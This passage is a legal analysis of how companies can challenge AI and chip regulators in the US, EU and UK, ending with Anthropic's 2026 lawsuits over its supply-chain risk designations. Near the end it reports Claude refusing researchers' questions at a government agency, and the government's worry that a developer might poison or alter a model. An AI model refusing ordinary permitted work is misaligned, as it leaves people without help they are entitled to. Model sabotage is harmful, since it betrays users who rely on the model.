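Exporters have also had trouble knowing which rules applied. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended licence requirements for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions, and added a new one for the weights of the most advanced AI models. Companies had to comply from May 15. On May 13, Commerce called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in a press release and said officials would not enforce it. The version of the release on the department's website said Commerce had "announced" the rule's rescission, while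 the PDF version said it had "initiated" the rescission.

A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the press release at Warren's request. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force because Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to repeal it. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. GAO rejected Commerce's argument that the press release was only a first step and not a final action, because every enforcement officer had already been told not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

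The formal repeal came in an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. That rule also removed the licence requirement for model weights. In the 18 months before the repeal, a company that relied on the press release may have been breaking a binding regulation. Commerce had promised not to punish anyone, but a later administration might not have felt bound by that promise, and the government has generally had five years to seek civil penalties. As FedEx found, a company can be liable without knowing that it broke the rules. Pillsbury wrote that the GAO decision left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

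With the press release, Commerce also stopped applying the Diffusion Rule's new exceptions, which had let some buyers get chips without a licence. A company that had planned around one of these exceptions couldn't challenge its loss under the APA. GAO's finding didn't help, because GAO can't cancel an agency's policy, and the law on sending rules to Congress largely keeps courts out of disputes about compliance. The is-informed letter that Anthropic received in June 2026 had an addressee and a date, whereas the press release was addressed to nobody in particular and its two versions gave different accounts of what Commerce had done.

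### Why exporters rarely sue

Exporters have reasons not to sue besides the weakness of their legal claims. They need future licences from the same office. Outright refusals are also rare. In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85% of applications, denied 2%, and returned most of the rest without a decision. Companies that settle a penalty case may also have to give up their access to court, as FedEx did in two settlements.

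Most exporters complain through others instead. A trade association can publish a survey without naming the member that has waited two years. Members of Congress can demand answers, as Warren did, and the 2018 Act requires Commerce to report its processing times to Congress every year. Warren's letter also asked for the 2024 report, which she had not received. None of this can produce a licence, but the individual exporter loses no goodwill.

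An exporter can also keep the review clock running at BIS by answering its questions the same day. The best chance to save a sale is in the 20 days after a warning letter, because the letter must describe any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider and name an official who can discuss them. After that, the only appeal is to the Under Secretary.

### What foreign buyers and governments can do

A foreign buyer depends on its supplier to apply for a licence and pursue the application. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that after the November 2026 rule, the chipmakers Samsung and TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences, and the Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips.

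A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, but the regulations don't allow an internal appeal of the decision. Moloney recommends that the committee in charge give listed companies the facts behind its decisions and set a more realistic timetable for removals. Other blacklists are easier to challenge. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block the Defense Department from treating it as a Chinese military company, and the department dropped the designation two months later. Xiaomi could use the APA because Congress had not exempted that list. The department's current list includes Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which all had chips approved in 2026.

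Governments, unlike companies, can bring complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and China filed one in December 2022 against the first US chip controls. WTO rules generally forbid members to restrict exports through licences, so the outcome would depend on the security exception. This exception lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military.

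The United States maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019 a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. Three days before China filed its complaint, panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no such emergency.

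The United States has a stronger security case on chips than on steel, because advanced processors have obvious military uses. The H200 policy has weakened that case. It is awkward to argue that a chip threatens essential security while approving exports of hundreds of thousands of them in return for a 25% share, under conditions that protect American customers' supply as well as American security. The government could reply that it still withholds its best chips and screens every buyer.

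Winning at the WTO would do China little good. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A losing government can still appeal, which stops the ruling from taking effect, as the United States did over steel. China's complaint had not reached a panel two years after it was filed. A final win could allow China to retaliate with WTO authorisation, but it would not compensate the companies that went without chips.

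China has had more success by bargaining. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, the United States loosened some controls. In November, BIS suspended for a year a rule that would have extended the Entity List to companies partly owned by listed firms. Kate Koren, who left BIS in January 2026, told NPR that changes of direction since the meeting have confused the agency and slowed its licensing, although thousands of applications had already piled up before the meeting.

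## Challenging regulators under EU and UK law (2024 to 2026)

The European Union doesn't require a licence for frontier models either, but its AI Act of 2024 has rules for them. The Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require a developer to take a model off the European market. Developers can challenge the Commission's binding decisions in the EU courts in Luxembourg, and don't face the exemption from review that defeats most American chip exporters. The deadlines are short, though, and compensation is almost as hard to get as in the United States.

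### What the Commission can do to a model

The Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers don't need permission to release these models, but they must document how they work. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission's AI Office then checks whether they have complied. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from August 2, 2026, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

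*Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request documents and information. If those don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. Under its procedural rules from July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may get the model's weights, the servers that host it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

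Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains the strongest powers. The Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a withdrawal doesn't require this and only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A developer could probably argue successfully that EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, so the Commission should need at least as much evidence to remove a model as to demand a new safeguard.

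The Commission could also argue that a developer cannot challenge a "request" until it is fined, because the EU courts cannot annul a mere recommendation. But the courts look at whether an act has binding effects, whatever its title. A request very likely does, because under *Article 101* a developer that ignores a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A cautious developer should therefore sue over the request itself, since its time to contest the withdrawal may run out before it is fined.

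Most disputes may never reach court. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. Limited staffing also suggests that formal action will be uncommon. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. As in the United States, a developer that postpones a launch after one of these dialogues has no decision to challenge in court.

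### The right to be heard

*Article 94* of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives model developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), part of the EU's product safety law. Before taking a measure, the Commission must give the developer at least 10 working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. It must also state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the developer how and by when to challenge it.

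Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The developer can also see the evidence in the Commission's file, but only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts.

Under the July rules, the Commission can order urgent interim measures against a developer, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to a public interest such as health or safety, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. The Commission could therefore block a model before anyone in Europe has used it.

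The power also has a shaky legal basis. The Commission adopted the rules under two articles of the Act that let it set the "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures against a model. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that only the EU's legislators could grant. The Commission would reply that Article 93 already lets it have a model withdrawn, so the rules only allow it to act sooner. That is a fair reply, but the rules allow the Commission to issue orders, while Article 93 provides for requests.

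An EU law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gave the AI Office further powers over applications that a developer builds on its own model. The office can order the developer to comply and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it does. The developer will also need an independent assessment before it can sell a few high-risk applications, mainly those that identify or categorise people by their faces or other physical features. The AI Office is responsible for these assessments and must have approved testing bodies carry them out. The assessments are the closest thing to a licence in the Act. The high-risk rules for these applications start in December 2027.

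### Four ways to the EU courts

A company starts its case in the General Court, and can appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice.

| Route | What it can achieve | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annulment (Article 263) | Cancels a binding decision | Two months |
| Failure to act (Article 265) | Establishes that an institution's silence is unlawful | Call on it to act, wait two months, then sue within two months |
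| Suspension and interim measures (Articles 278 and 279) | Freezes the position while the main case continues | Any time after the main case has begun |
| Damages (Articles 268 and 340) | Compensation | Five years |

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (2012), the court can annul a Commission decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural requirement, infringed the treaties or other EU law, or misused its powers. These grounds largely match those in section 706 of the US Administrative Procedure Act. On technical questions, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon, the judges look only for a manifest error, so a developer is more likely to win by arguing that the Commission denied it a required hearing than by disputing a test result.

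The two-month time limit for challenging a Commission decision normally starts when the Commission notifies the developer. If it runs from publication in the EU's Official Journal instead, it starts 14 days after publication, according to Mertel's 2023 lecture *Direct Actions before the General Court*. Every claimant gets ten more days for distance, wherever it is based. After that, the decision normally stands even if it was unlawful. By comparison, an American company usually has six years to bring a claim under the US Administrative Procedure Act.

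If a challenge succeeds, the court annuls the decision and the Commission must do what the judgment requires. The Commission may also make a new, lawful decision. The court has more freedom over fines, which it can reduce or increase.

### When the Commission does nothing

Delay matters less in a system without licences, but it can still harm developers. Some may have fixed a fault and be waiting for the Commission to lift a restriction, and from 2027 others will be waiting for an assessment. Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires a developer to call on the Commission to act before suing. If the Commission hasn't "defined its position" within two months, the developer has another two months to sue. A developer that writes on March 1 can therefore sue from May 1 until about July 1.

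The courts strictly enforce the requirement to call on the institution to act before suing. In *Case T‑261/24* (July 2026), the General Court rejected a failure-to-act claim by a Lithuanian cargo terminal objecting to EU sanctions on potash from Belarus, because the terminal had not done so. The court also said that it had no power to issue the direction the company wanted. A successful claimant under Article 265 therefore gets a ruling that the silence is unlawful, and the treaty obliges the institution to remedy it. An American court can set a deadline and demand progress reports, as the D.C. Circuit did over the phone refunds.

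The claim also fails if the Commission had no duty to act. Mertel's lecture describes the action as covering failures to adopt a binding act despite a duty to do so. A developer waiting for an assessment it has applied for should meet that test. A rival that wants the Commission to investigate another company's model probably wouldn't, because the Commission can choose whom to investigate.

The weakness of this remedy is that the Commission can end the case by replying. Even a refusal counts as taking a position, and the developer then has to start again with an annulment claim. But the developer will have a decision to challenge within a few months, whereas applicants in the United States have lost cases after waiting about two years. The two-month period isn't a deadline for every kind of decision, however. Where EU law sets no time limit, the judges still ask how long the matter reasonably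 needed, which leaves some of the vagueness of the American test.

### Keeping a model online during the case

A case in the General Court commonly lasts more than a year, by which time a model may be obsolete. Suing does not suspend the Commission's decision, so the developer has to ask the court's president for a suspension or another interim measure under Articles 278 and 279 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). If necessary, the president can issue an order within days that preserves the status quo.

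To succeed, the developer needs a case that looks arguable and urgent, and its interest must outweigh the public's. Most companies fail on urgency, which requires serious and irreparable harm, because EU judges generally treat financial loss as reparable. They make an exception if the loss would threaten the company's survival or do lasting damage to its market position. The judges count the resources of the whole corporate group, so a developer owned by one of the largest technology companies could hardly claim that its survival was at risk. It would do better to argue that its customers will rebuild their products around a rival's model and never come back.

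In Europe, the possibility of damages counts against granting an urgent order, even though companies rarely win damages. The bar on damages in the United States has the opposite effect, because it helps a claimant show irreparable harm.

### An unlawful withdrawal without compensation

Article 340 requires the European Union to compensate for damage caused by its institutions, and Article 268 sends these claims to the EU's own courts. EU law has no list of exceptions like the one in the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the courts have set three conditions. The institution must have committed a "sufficiently serious breach" of a rule, the rule must be meant to give individuals rights, and the breach must have caused the loss. If it had discretion, the breach is serious only if the institution "manifestly and gravely" exceeded the limits of that discretion.

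The case of Artegodan, a small German drug maker, shows how demanding this is. Artegodan sold Tenuate retard, an appetite suppressant containing amfepramone. In March 2000 the Commission ordered EU countries to withdraw their approvals for medicines containing amfepramone, because experts had come to doubt that they worked well enough. Artegodan sued, and the General Court annulled the decision in 2002. It held that the Commission had no power to make the order, and that the conditions for withdrawing an approval were not met because no new scientific data had appeared. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003 on the first ground alone.

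Artegodan then claimed almost €1.5 million, plus future marketing costs, according to Agence Europe's *Pharmaceutical firm Artegodan seeks damages for illegal removal of its anti-obesity medicine* (2006). It lost in the General Court's *Artegodan GmbH v European Commission* (2010). The judges held that the rules dividing power between the EU and its member countries don't exist to protect companies, so the Commission's lack of power gave Artegodan no claim. The Commission had also broken the rule on withdrawing approvals, which does protect drug makers, but the judges thought the mistake excusable because the scientific and legal questions were complicated.

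In *Artegodan v Commission and Germany* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Artegodan's appeal. The company had argued that the Commission had little or no discretion, so any breach should be serious enough to justify compensation. The Court replied that judges must also consider how complex the situation was. Salvatore (2017) concludes in *An Illegitimate Decision to Withdraw Medicinal Products from the Market* that an unlawful withdrawal is not enough in itself to bring compensation.

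The case is unfavourable to a developer seeking damages. The developer's best argument for annulling an interim order is that the Commission lacked the power to make one, but that argument may not help in a damages claim. Assessing a frontier model is also at least as complicated as assessing a slimming pill, and the Commission would have no earlier cases to follow.

A developer has a better chance of winning damages if the Commission failed to hear it first. Suppose the Commission had ordered the 18-day shutdown that cost the developer $50 million when the matter wasn't urgent, without giving it the 10 working days to respond. The right to be heard plainly protects the developer, and the Commission has no discretion to skip it. A comparable claim partly succeeded after the Commission blocked the French company Schneider Electric's takeover of its rival Legrand in 2001. The Commission hadn't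 clearly told Schneider about one of its objections, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2009 that this was serious enough for damages.

Schneider had claimed more than €1.6 billion, mainly because it had sold Legrand at a low price. The Court refused that part because Schneider had chosen when to sell, and let it recover only the cost of taking part in the Commission's second review. The developer would face a similar problem with causation, because it would have to show that it could have changed the Commission's mind if it had been heard. The Commission would argue that it would have shut the model down anyway. Even so, a European developer with this claim has some prospect of recovering damages, while the American developer has almost none.

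### Customers and the EU courts

A developer, whether foreign or European, can always challenge a decision addressed to it. For anyone else, Article 263 requires the decision to be "of direct and individual concern to them". Kucko (2017), in *Status of Natural or Legal Persons*, explains that those challenging certain rules of general application need to show only direct concern. An order to withdraw one company's model is not a general rule, so customers would have to show both direct and individual concern.

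Few customers could challenge a Commission decision that led to a model's withdrawal directly in the EU courts. Since a 1963 case about a German importer of clementines, the courts have asked whether a decision affects the claimant because of something that distinguishes it from everyone else. The importer lost because any business could import clementines, just as any business can subscribe to a chatbot. A hospital that relied on the withdrawn model to read scans would suffer harm, but so would every other hospital that used it. A firm would have a stronger argument if it had built its whole product on the model and the Commission had specifically considered its position.

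The customer still has two indirect routes. If the developer challenges the Commission's order in court, the customer can ask to intervene in support. It can also sue the developer for breach of contract in a national court. If the developer cites the order as its defence, the national judge can ask the Court of Justice whether the order was valid. The ruling would come far too late to restore the service, but it might decide who bears the loss.

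### Judicial review in the UK

The AI Act doesn't apply to services offered only in the UK, and the UK Parliament has not passed an equivalent. A British developer or customer would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. In England and Wales, the claimant must file promptly, within three months at most, and needs the court's permission to proceed. The judge can cancel a decision that was unlawful, irrational or procedurally unfair. UK ministers have no immunity from these claims, and a minister who disobeys an injunction can be in contempt of court.

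Customers can establish standing more easily in the English courts than in the EU courts, because a claimant in England needs only a "sufficient interest". A hospital that lost access to its model would almost certainly have one. But the judge must normally refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant would have been much the same without the regulator's error, so a failure to hold a hearing may not be enough to win a remedy.

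A judge can order an official to make an overdue decision, usually without dictating the result. As in the United States, most of the cases concern immigration. In 2007 the High Court heard claims from asylum seekers who had waited years for the Home Office to decide their fresh claims. Mr Justice Collins held that such cases would rarely succeed unless the delay was so excessive as to be manifestly unreasonable, or the claimant was suffering some particular harm that officials had failed to relieve. A company waiting for permission to sell a model could point to its losses, but these may not count as particular harm because other applicants in the queue are losing money too.

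A claimant who wins a judicial review has no general right to damages. To get them, the claimant has to show that the official's act was also a civil wrong or that it breached the Human Rights Act 1998. In 2008 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed compensation for "serious fault" by public bodies, a test similar to the EU's. The government opposed the proposal, and the Law Commission dropped it in 2010.

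A claim under the Human Rights Act is the most promising route for a company, because the Act protects its property and allows damages. Solar panel installers brought such a claim after ministers proposed in 2011 that a subsidy cut take effect before the consultation on it had closed. The Court of Appeal held in 2015 that the installers' signed contracts were property and that the proposal had unlawfully interfered with them. An AI company could make the same argument about its contracts with customers, which American takings law has mostly left unprotected since *Omnia*. The government can still justify an interference that strikes a fair balance between the company's rights and the public interest, and a national security reason would make that much easier.

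A company that suspects a regulator of bad faith can sue for misfeasance in public office, the civil wrong of deliberately abusing official power. In the leading case, thousands of depositors in BCCI, a bank that collapsed in 1991, sued the Bank of England for licensing it and failing to close it in time. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that claimants must prove that the official meant to injure them, or that the official knew the act was unlawful and would probably cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. Even extreme carelessness isn't enough. The trial started in 2004, and the claimants gave up in November 2005. A developer would need rare evidence, such as an internal message admitting that officials had no power to block its model.

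### Could a British minister switch off an AI service?

No UK law in force gives ministers a power designed for this. Several older ones come close:

- Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations that prohibit "specified activities", which could include running a model or a data centre. They need an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down.
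- The Communications Act 2003 lets a minister have the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, suspend a communications provider on grounds of public safety or national security. A chatbot probably falls outside that definition, but some of the facilities that connect a data centre may not.
- The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or unwind deals, including purchases of software and other technology. A company has only 28 days to seek judicial review. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by the investment company LetterOne, which ministers had forced to sell a broadband business, and the judge gave their view of the security risk great weight.
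- The Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom to seek an order cutting off a service that breaks its rules. Ofcom has to persuade a court first, and the Act covers only some AI services.

The emergency regulations give ministers the widest power and companies probably the poorest chance of compensation, since the statute lets ministers confiscate property "with or without compensation". A company could still challenge the regulations under the Human Rights Act, though few judges would overrule ministers during an emergency.

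Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but by December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill to create them. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate larger data centres as essential services and let a minister give them directions on national security grounds. The bill is about attacks on computer systems, so a minister who used this power because of what a model could do would risk a legal challenge on the ground that Parliament granted it for another purpose.

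These British remedies work only against British decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 because of an American order, which no British court could cancel.

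## Anthropic's lawsuits over its supply-chain designations (February to December 2026)

In 2026 Anthropic sued the US government over two official findings that its products endangered military computer systems. A judge in California cancelled one in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September on largely the same facts. Both cases tested the rights to fair procedure and free speech that a developer would rely on against a licensing office, although neither concerned a licence.

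### Two limits on use

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by the military. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

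On February 24 Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth warned that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

In a Truth Social post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to make the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He did not sign the formal determinations until March 3, and Anthropic received them on March 4. They were based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract.

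### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth used two procurement laws. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress first passed in 2010, lets the department exclude a supplier from national security systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and covers risks from "any person".

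Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit and are due within 60 days of the notice, as Lawfare explained. Section 3252 has no such provision, so Anthropic challenged that designation, along with the two social media announcements, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit challenge on March 9.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
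| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, both announcements and other agencies' bans | The exclusion notice |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | Injunction, March 26 | Stay refused, April 8 |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the government, September 25, by 2 to 1 |

Section 3252 also has a bar on court review that applies when the government limits what it discloses about a decision. A Lawfare commentary argued that the bar might protect only the choice to keep information secret, and that Anthropic had several ways around it in any case. The government eventually filed its whole record publicly, and the judge decided the case in full.

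### An injunction in March, a refusal in April

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stopped the government from carrying out the announcements and the section 3252 designation. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* restored the situation that existed before February 27, but did not require the department to buy Claude or keep using it. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

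The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 instead left the section 4713 exclusion in force. The three judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Metz (2026), in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they called it a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and weighed it against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. They did not halt the exclusion, but they sped up the case and heard argument on May 19.

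National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* pointed out that the order did not endorse the designation and left open whether the court could suspend such an exclusion at all. That is fair, but it is little comfort to an excluded company.

The D.C. Circuit judges saw the harm to Anthropic as lost revenue, whereas Lin treated a violation of the Constitution as irreparable in itself. By August her injunction had been in force for five months, and the government could not point to any harm it had caused. She relied on this when she made the injunction permanent. The D.C. Circuit had no comparable period to consider.

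### Fair procedure when security is at stake

Due process is the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the law protects. The leading case on how it applies to security decisions is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. President Obama ordered it to sell them after a review by CFIUS, the committee that examines foreign investment. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that they could still review the procedure behind it. The court ruled that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but did not question the President's judgment about the wind farms.

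Two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung, did better in 2021 by challenging the evidence instead. Both won injunctions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) against the Defense Department's finding that they were linked to China's military. In Xiaomi's case, the department had relied largely on the company's work on 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. The judge thought this evidence was too weak and that the department had read the statute too broadly.

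In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit decided *Hesai v. Department of Defense*, a case brought by a Chinese maker of laser sensors that is on the same department's current list. Harm to reputation alone doesn't trigger due process. A company must also show that the government took away a legal right, which lawyers call "stigma-plus". Hesai qualified because the listing made it automatically ineligible for certain government contracts and financial assistance. Before listing Hesai, the department therefore had to warn it, disclose the unclassified material and let it reply in writing, unless the department could show a particular need for urgency, for which a general appeal to national security was not enough. But Hesai had proved only procedural errors, so the judges sent the decision back to the department and left the company on the list in the meantime.

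Anthropic wrote to the D.C. Circuit the next day about a new decision, presumably *Hesai*. Nine days after *Hesai*, Lin based her own due process ruling on it.

### The California ruling

Lin decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She gave her reasons in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

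For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the officials' actions. Most of the evidence came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

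The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. It argued that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term was reason enough, but Lin was unconvinced. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Michael kept negotiating after writing his memo, and on March 4, a day after the designation, he told Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said, which suggests that accepting the term would not have prevented the designation.

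Courts normally give officials more room to react to the speech of government employees and contractors than to the public's speech. Lin held that this leniency covers ending a contract, but not a government-wide ban combined with an order to private companies to stay away. She thought the government would lose under the lenient test too. At the hearing, she had asked its lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

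Anthropic also won on due process, because it had no notice of the department's case until it sued. Notice mattered because the department had misunderstood the technology. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Nobody contradicted Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot reach it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. By the summer the government had dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future model before delivery. Lin reasoned that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding beforehand, and that a worry about future models was hardly urgent, since the department decides when to install them.

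She accepted that the government can often use section 3252 lawfully without giving advance notice, because most targets will be foreign actors without constitutional rights or because there is a real emergency. But Anthropic was a domestic company with a large government business, and nobody had shown an emergency.

Then she turned to the statute. It is aimed at covert sabotage, and in her view a supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not become an "adversary". Hegseth had also skipped steps that Congress and his own department required:

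- He stated that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.
- His letters to congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the law demands.
- The risk assessment came from Michael, the contract negotiator, when the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin also concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael finished his memo the following Monday and Hegseth signed on the Tuesday. No document from before that Friday identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The government had threatened before the designation to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence, and had since discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. Lin found this hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

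### When a social media post is a decision

The ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had appeared only in Hegseth's post. The government conceded that he had no power to issue it, and argued that the court should therefore not read it as an order. Lin answered that an official's lack of authority does not make a decision any less final, because otherwise the least lawful orders would escape review. The post came from the head of the department, took effect at once and threatened companies with the loss of military work. This part of the ruling would help any company challenging a restriction that was announced only in a public statement, at least where the APA applies.

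She was stricter with the agencies that followed Trump's post, finding that eight of them, including the Treasury and the State Department, had imposed an unlawful sanction under the APA by ordering an end to their use of Claude. The claim failed against five others, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record showed only interim steps.

Anthropic lost one claim entirely, that Trump's order was ultra vires (beyond his legal authority). Judge Lin rejected it because alleging that a President exceeded a statute does not raise a constitutional claim, and because Anthropic had mentioned the procurement statutes only in passing. Exporters rely heavily on this kind of claim, but it failed here even though Lin found the same order to be unconstitutional retaliation.

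### Cancelling, sending back or forbidding

The government asked Lin to send the designation back to the department without cancelling it, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. Lin instead ordered *vacatur*, which cancelled the designation, because the errors were more serious than in *Hesai* and the government offered no evidence that cancellation would cause disruption. Hesai might still belong on the list after a proper hearing, whereas Lin had found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the statutory definition.

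The government then argued that Lin could not grant an injunction as well as cancelling the decision. The Supreme Court has suggested that a judge who can fix the problem by cancelling a decision should not also issue an injunction. Lin found that cancellation would not be enough, because it would leave Trump's order in place and allow agencies to start carrying it out again. An injunction also guards against new acts of retaliation. Anthropic estimated that without one it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026.

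Under the injunction, the department can still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. Lin refused to delay the injunction by even seven days.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority on September 25, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude presented a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas had also written the *Changji Esquel* opinion against a listed Chinese exporter.

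The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in section 4713, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". According to the National Law Review (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, a supplier's motive is irrelevant.

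Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had looked at what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and dismissed it. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

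The majority also accepted that no milder measure would be enough, since the department could reasonably prefer to cut ties with Anthropic completely rather than check its systems one by one. It doubted that the label had done much harm, noting that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin had given little weight to similar evidence of the company's growth, because her injunction was protecting the company at the time.

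The majority held that a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process, given the need to act quickly. The department had skipped steps that section 4713 requires before an exclusion. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority called this harmless because it believed a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

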